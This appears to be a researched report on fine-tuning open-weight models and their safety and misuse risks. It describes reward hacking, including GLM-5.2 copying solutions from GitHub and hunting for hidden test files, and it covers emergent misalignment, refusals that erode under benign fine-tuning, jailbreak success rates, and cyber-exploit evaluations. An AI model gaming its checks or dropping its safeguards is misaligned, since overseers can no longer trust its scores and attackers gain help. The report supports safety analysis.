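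An adapter removes much of this expense. At Tinker's November price of $14.58 per million tokens, training GLM-5.3 on a million attempts of 75,000 tokens each would cost about $1.1 million, not counting the cost of generating the attempts. Many companies could pay that, but they would also need good tasks and people who know how to use them, and neither comes with the weights. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), thinks the biggest reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones is probably that they release new models much sooner after training them. He also credits Z.ai's skill, built up since its first GLM model in 2021, and argues that a company can't simply distill environments or the systems that run them. *Li²SAO* adds that Z.ai's method depends on pretraining the value model, and that neither that model nor the process for building it is public. By early September,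 GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones, although private versions don't appear there.

Small teams can do much more with small models and narrow tasks. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA as especially attractive for reinforcement learning on a single chip with models of about 7 billion weights. *TUDUM*'s supervised stage used four H200s. The shop could rent what it needs. If it trained Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with 2,000 complaints, eight attempts at each and 1,500 tokens per attempt, it would generate and train on 24 million tokens. At $1.00 per million for generation and $1.50 per million for training, this would cost about $60, plus a little for reading the complaints.

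Fine-tuning expertise may become cheaper too. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can fine-tune other models, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2. The shop could ask such an agent to write the training program and the simulated customers, but the shop would still have to decide what counts as a solved problem.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its trainer wanted. If the shop counts a problem as solved when the simulated customer says so, the model may learn to refund everybody, including people who have already been refunded. If the shop rewards avoided refunds, the model may learn to close the chat immediately. In both cases the training software works correctly and the average reward goes up.

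The advantage formula reinforces rare successes most strongly, including those achieved by cheating. If a fraction m of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). On a task so hard that seven of eight attempts fail honestly and one succeeds by cheating, the cheating attempt has an advantage of +2.65, more than either honest success in the kettle example. Training may therefore spread a trick even if the model rarely finds it.

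Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacked its rewards more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. During training on coding tasks, the model downloaded finished solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub and searched the computer for hidden test files, The Decoder reported. Z.ai added a filter that caught suspicious commands and a second language model that checked whether each one was a shortcut. If it was, the system returned dummy data and let the attempt continue, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

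For GLM-5.3, Z.ai also tested each verifier, the program that assigns the reward, before training with it. According to Baseten, the verifier had to reward a known correct solution and give no reward to an agent that did nothing or left the task unfinished. The shop could copy these checks with three sample conversations: one where the customer gets the refund, one where the model never replies, and one where it promises a refund but doesn't issue it. These checks would not catch a model that refunds everybody, so the shop would also need complaints where the model should refuse a refund.

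Models can also cheat on benchmarks. For several tests, Z.ai restricted internet access or removed files that might give away the answer, and for two of them it replaced some of the original cheating checks because they rejected honest solutions. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, points out that a model can succeed on ExploitBench without exploiting the intended bug. Depending on the model, between 36 and 83 percent of successes used the intended bug.

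A customer who rents a finished model can leave most of this work to the provider, though the provider may also miss things. An owner who retrains the model has to do it themselves. A rising score is poor evidence that the training is working, so someone at the shop needs to read a sample of the conversations, particularly those with the highest rewards, and set aside some test complaints that the reward function never scores.

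## What fine-tuning does to safety training, and safeguards built to survive it

Training a model on the clinic's 2,000 examples or the shop's simulated complaints could make it more willing to help with a burglary, even though neither dataset has anything to do with burglary. Later training changes the same weights that safety training works through. When the clinic fine-tunes the model, the training lowers the loss on the clinic's examples, and that loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

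In the burglary example, raising one score was enough to turn a likely refusal into likely help. A change like that only releases what the model already knew about burglary, without teaching it anything new. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain much as they were.

### Refusals that weaken by accident

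*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that harmless, commonly used training data could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using only harmless data and mostly LoRA, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. One language model judged whether each answer complied, and a second model's judgments almost always matched.

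In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the shares for the LoRA versions of five of the models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Versions that kept refusing | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13.2–21.9% |
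| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7–15.3% | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3–8.3% | 11.8–47.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% |

The judges saw only the opening of each answer, so the figures measure how often a model complied with a request, not whether its help was useful.

Broad collections of everyday instructions usually did more damage than narrow exercises such as mathematics problems. The clinic's task is narrow, but the clinic can't rely on this pattern. Mathematics training raised OLMo's compliance by 23 to 35 points. It barely affected Llama-3.1-8B in this study, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to the same model from the same kind of training. Even when Cao's team repeated a training run and changed only the random seed, compliance typically differed by about 5 points and once by 26. The clinic therefore can't tell from its data whether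 the assistant will still refuse, so it has to test the finished model and retest it after every retraining.

A model might stop refusing because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each original model. The probe labels a request harmful if a weighted sum of those numbers is high enough. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

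At the last token of the user's request, the old probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including the one that complied 91.7 percent of the time. A few tokens later, where the model computes the first word of its reply, the gap between the two kinds of request had typically shrunk to 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, and to 87 percent in the versions that kept refusing. The gap was smaller in versions that complied more. These results show what information the model's internal numbers contain, but not whether the model uses it.

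Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their account, pretraining gives a model its representations of harmful content, and safety training routes those representations to a refusal. They measured how easily small changes in the weights disturb that route. They took the gradient g of the log-probability of a correct refusal, averaged ggᵀ over many examples, and used the largest eigenvalue of that average as the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After a short harmless fine-tune, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose by a factor of 1.2.

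The models' behaviour changed just as unevenly. After fine-tuning, models that had given almost no unsafe answers gave them to as many as 85.7 percent of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. Guo's team found that refusals collapsed about as badly after training on the examples that conflicted least with the safety training as after training on those that conflicted most. This is evidence against an older explanation, which attributes the damage to a few unusual examples that conflict directly with the safety training. LoRA gave some protection with small data sets and less with larger ones.

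Accidental damage is at least easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a small number of safety examples, and making replies begin with a fixed refusal phrase halved unsafe answers without changing any weights. The clinic could include some refusals among its 2,000 examples. It could also use a method such as *RefusalGuard*, which during training preserves the internal structure that refusals depend on. This method kept refusals much better than standard LoRA did, with competitive results in mathematics.

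These remedies depend on the owner wanting to keep the model's refusals. Deliberately removing the refusals is cheap. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this has been done through a provider's fine-tuning service as well as on downloaded weights, although a provider can still filter the tuned model's output.

### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when someone asks a model for something harmful, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues described a fine-tuned model that gave malicious answers to harmless questions. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. When they asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment; a model is usually described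 as misaligned when its behaviour departs from what people want.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen because they had produced interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though neither measures how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

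*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving people dangerous code they didn't ask for.

Insecure code is only one of many triggers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice recommended that someone short of money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. This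 should worry the shop's finance director, because a reward for avoided refunds also rewards a model for serving people badly, though nobody has tested one. When Wang's team studied a more ordinary failure, reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of 12 open-weight models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found it in the large models GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B.

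Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and tested each result for eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ after it, its score for that behaviour is

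Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5. The average scores across all data sets and behaviours were 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two studies are hard to reconcile completely, but several differences may explain part of the conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found their consistent cases in models above 70 billion weights, and Domingues's team tested none that large. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, which may have limited how much the adapters could change. The usual questions can also miss a lot. The insecure-code models in this study scored zero on Betley's eight questions even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

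The leading explanation is that the model learns a character rather than a fact. Pretraining text is full of villains, con artists and bullies, and a model must represent such people to predict what they say next. When training rewards bad answers in one field, the easiest change may be to strengthen that representation, which then affects answers in every field. Wang and colleagues searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature among 2.1 million. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar experiments on four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned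 answers up to 62 percent of the time, and the web pages that best matched such features included stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a shared structure of this kind in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. However, the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so misalignment may have fallen simply because the model did not learn what it was being trained to do. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley's comparison. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and models trained on the same code presented as being for teaching purposes did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

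Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on the length of training. Their models learned to write insecure code early and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier saved version had at least 90 percent of the skill and no detectable misalignment. This is compatible with the persona explanation because it concerns when the change happens, not what changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the spread would look surprising if researchers judged similarity by the base model's own representations. Domingues and colleagues consider the matter unsettled because each explanation rests on different models, data and tests.

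An owner can reverse this misalignment more easily than researchers can explain it. Wang's team fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. But Domingues's team cite later work in which some treatments only hid the behaviour, which came back when the prompt contained certain cues. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that the misalignment is gone if the test questions don't resemble the data that caused it.

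### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

If later training can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried this with biology. They compiled a list of terms common in research that could help someone make a biological weapon, then used a program to flag any training document containing at least two of them. In the stricter version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. In the other, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

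The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology. They first repaired the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent. On the harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

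The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave them none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly defeated a defence added after pretraining. These results fit the wrapper description, because further training can uncover an ability that safety training has hidden, but a model that never learned something has to learn it from the beginning.

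The paper acknowledges that this protection is limited. In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not a lot, and anyone equipped for a short training run could afford a longer one. The authors think good training material may be a more serious obstacle. Their biology material was fairly harmless, yet the wider collection of tests and texts it belongs to cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The models were also small, had no chat training and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. A larger model might piece together more from the documents that remain.

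Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers, cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It adds that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why. O'Brien's team also tried adding documents with false information about dangerous biology, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

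Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from the training data, and even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspect that a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognize and avoid it. A model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory procedure but not to be rude, and that knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find. If O'Brien's team are right, no filter will give a model durable refusals or protect it from emergent misalignment.

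### Making weights resist further training

Most developers already have a pretrained model and would rather protect it than start again. One family of methods tries to make the model's dangerous knowledge unusable. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on both harmless and dangerous texts. Training preserves the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on the harmless texts, but pushes those on the dangerous texts in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later layers can't use them. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm disturbs the activations at each step in whatever way best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance.

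Another family tries to limit what the model can learn afterwards. The developer simulates an owner who trains the model on a dangerous subject, looks at how much the simulated owner gained, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that gain. In simplified form, the aim is to find weights w that minimize

U(w) − λH(w*),

where U is the loss on useful tasks, w* is what the weights become after the simulated training, H is the loss on the dangerous subject and λ sets the balance. Ordinary training makes a model good at something. This makes it a poor starting point for learning something, which is harder, because the developer has to anticipate how strangers will train it. A real owner can choose other examples, another learning rate or a longer run, and Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against only a narrow range of attacks.

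Independent testers have repeatedly undone such defences, including those designed to survive further training, with much less effort than the original papers suggested. Defences that held for longer usually reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency. The survey leaves open whether better algorithms would help or whether training after pretraining can never thoroughly remove some kinds of knowledge. It states as certain that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the resources this takes. Casper and O'Brien, who led the survey, also led *Deep Ignorance*, which may have influenced their preference for filtering, but the failures they list were reported by many other groups.

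A developer could also withhold part of the model. In a split deployment, the user runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so nobody outside the developer has a complete set of weights to retrain. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Alternatively, the user could hold only encrypted weights, but current cryptographic methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, not hundreds of billions. Both approaches make the user depend on the developer's server again, which most people download weights to avoid.

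Few developers report using any of these methods. The survey examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind, often in a few sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI had published tests of what its model, gpt-oss, could do after hostile fine-tuning. The others may have done more than they documented, but the survey also points out that private companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards for models they give away.

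### What filtering costs and what it misses

A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's use of dangerous material in the prompt, but no combination of defences survived every attack the team tried. Anyone who connects a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of papers can therefore restore some of the knowledge the filter removed.

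It is uncertain how much this weakness matters. If the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. If it is scattered and technical, the user has to know what to look for, and human experts search better than beginners. A model ignorant of virology may also search poorly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models. A company that rents out access could even make use of the weakness by running a filtered model for everybody and connecting it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts. A developer who publishes the weights cannot keep such a library closed to some users.

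Filters also take out material that honest users need. "Pathogen" is one of the flagged terms, and a clinic has ordinary reasons to want a model trained on text about pathogens. O'Brien's team checked that their models could still answer questions on general science and on school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because the questions overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. That was sensible, but it left any loss of ordinary knowledge in those two subjects unmeasured.

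Harmful and useful knowledge overlap even more in computer security. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A programmer fixing a memory error needs to understand how it arises and what an intruder could do with it, and the same explanation would help the intruder. Deleting every document about such errors would probably make the model write less secure code, while deleting only the attack instructions would leave most of the understanding in place.

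Even if documents are filtered, a model may also learn much of the skill through practice, as GLM-5.3 seems to have done with exploits during post-training. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict the coding tasks used in training as well as the documents, but long coding tasks made GLM-5.3 worth releasing.

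## How much open weights add to misuse

GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals, but those facts don't show how much harm its release has caused. Someone who wants to break into a company's network could already use search engines, published hacking tools, older open-weight models or rented models. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with these tools.

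### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add. The analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Many studies of misuse had not compared the risk with and without open models. A study might show that a model can write a convincing phishing email without testing whether that email fools more people than the ones scammers already send.

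NTIA used the same idea in July 2024 and included closed models among the technologies to compare against. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones.

A simple formula shows what an estimate needs. Suppose attackers make N attempts a month, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does harm h on average. The marginal risk of a release is

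M = N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀,

where 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it. Say that without it, criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, 2 percent succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $1 million. If the weights raise the success rate to 3 percent, they add $500,000. If they also make attacks so cheap that criminals try twice as often, they add $2 million. If defenders then use the same weights to fix enough flaws to bring the success rate back to 2 percent, the addition falls to $1 million.

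Nearly all tests of open-weight models measure something related to p, the probability that an attempt at misuse succeeds. They don't measure how many more people will try or how much harm each success will cause.

### Hacking tests

The most systematic comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that need about ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

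To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which short tasks don't show, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Getting through it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 on the same network and on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards full control of the target. The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

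| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score | Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32.2% | 0 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 76.2% | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately built in a path for the attack. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended" company systems if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They ran the US models with external safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the institutes did.

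GLM-5.3 changed the situation within weeks. Anthropic tested it against Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had shown only to selected partners in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent), according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The difference is too small to rank the two models with any confidence. On another 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of its trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 never did so on those tasks, according to *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the hosting company Donweb.

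Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that such models are dangerous, so outside checks matter. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Still, GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model from April, not with the newest ones. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

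Some of these scores may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker's model would not have this advantage with a company's private code, but it would with the popular open-source software that many real targets run. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of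 their ability.

The research organization Epoch AI came closer to real conditions by testing GLM-5.3 on current browsers. Its *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing the code for a Firefox fix and users receiving the update. For about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. A Russian Linux site's summary of the research, *GLM-5.3*, reports that this worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The same approach failed on Chrome after Epoch spent about $100,000. Mozilla closed the hole on 27 October, before Epoch published.

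### How far behind, and what the delay is worth

The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. For cyber ability, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Other measurements vary, even for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag than CAISI does. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest lag in the table.

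| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 | EconoTimes, citing CAISI |
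| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 | Barry |

Part of the variation comes from the tests. AISI trusts its short tasks more than its network attacks, because it has far fewer networks and because a model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack either hacking skill or the ability to complete long tasks. The lag also depends on which dates are used. Measuring from a closed model's release leaves out the months when only its developer had it. Measuring to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 gives a lag two weeks shorter than measuring to the day people could download it.

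While open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models and most attackers can't. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners for this reason, and that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The head start lasted less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

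Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. If those three stages take f, r and u months, the software is safe in time only if

f + r + u < L,

where L is the lag. Suppose a partner needs two months to find a flaw in a hospital's records system, the software's maker needs one month to fix it, and the hospital takes three months to install the update. With a lag of seven months, the hospital is safe with a month to spare. With a lag of four, it spends two months exposed to attackers with an equally capable model. Epoch's experiment exposes a further problem, since publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. And software that no partner examined gets no benefit from the head start.

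The lag may not stay the same. AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests. In general ability, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on Raschka's index.

The lag in hacking can also differ from the lag in other skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploits. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as US officials allege, those answers would have included little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is plausible but hard to check without Moonshot's training data. Even if so, filters on a rented model can't stop another developer from training its own model in the same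 skills through practice, as Z.ai apparently did with GLM-5.3. Closed developers could lengthen the lag by keeping their best models to themselves, but then fewer defenders would have them.

### What an attacker gains by downloading

An attacker who already rents a model has three reasons to prefer a private copy: it may cost less, it refuses fewer requests, and no provider monitors how it is used.

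The difference in refusals is large, at least between GLM-5.2 and Claude. The nonprofit SaferAI gave both models offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. The two results are compatible if the model responds mainly to how a request is worded, since CAISI's requests stated a harmful purpose and many real hacking tasks don't.

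Anthropic reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3. In simulated attacks, its testers got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same methods never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would help with an attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded.

Claude may also be the wrong comparison, because a criminal can rent any model and some are easier to jailbreak. The Next Web reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both had universal jailbreaks, and that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of them. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 therefore depends on the most capable model that a criminal can rent and jailbreak. A private copy is still more useful to the criminal, because a provider can patch its model once it learns of a jailbreak and may have suspended the attacker's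 account by then. But the difference is smaller than SaferAI's figures suggest.

AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone with $1,000 could therefore pay for about 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with V4-Pro. Those extra attempts might matter more to attackers than a few points of success rate.

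Those prices are for models hosted by a company, which can keep records and close accounts. To avoid that, a user has to run the model privately. GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight high-end chips, which costs about $38 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier. An organized gang with steady work could afford that, but it is expensive for a beginner who wants to try something once. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop but are much less capable.

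For phishing and fraud, downloading a model replaces something criminals could already buy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that criminals without a private copy of a model buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from other criminals. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that they could now make their own versions of those tools with GLM-5.2 and use them for phishing emails and fraud scripts.

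### What people have done with open and rented models

The best-documented harm from open weights comes from image models. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. The forum's users favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion, which they could run at home without being monitored.

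Fine-tuning has made it easy to target particular people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants, mostly LoRA adapters, for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. About 96 percent depicted women, and many were meant for sexual images. Training such an adapter can take as few as 20 photographs. Kapoor and Bommasani's team had already judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual deepfakes, but low at the time for finding software flaws.

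Closed image models can cause the same harm very quickly if the provider allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in response to the outcry, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded in 2022.

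Sellers of fraud tools have used open-weight or rented models, whichever was convenient. WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on criminal forums in 2023, was reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks examined newer tools sold under the same name and found that one sent its requests to Grok and another used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

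Most publicly documented break-ins involving AI have used closed models. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test. Open models have also been used in attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that sent requests to an Alibaba Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face, and linked the malware to a Russian military hacking group. *GLM-5.3* cites Nathan Lambert's observation that closed models account for most of the documented attacks.

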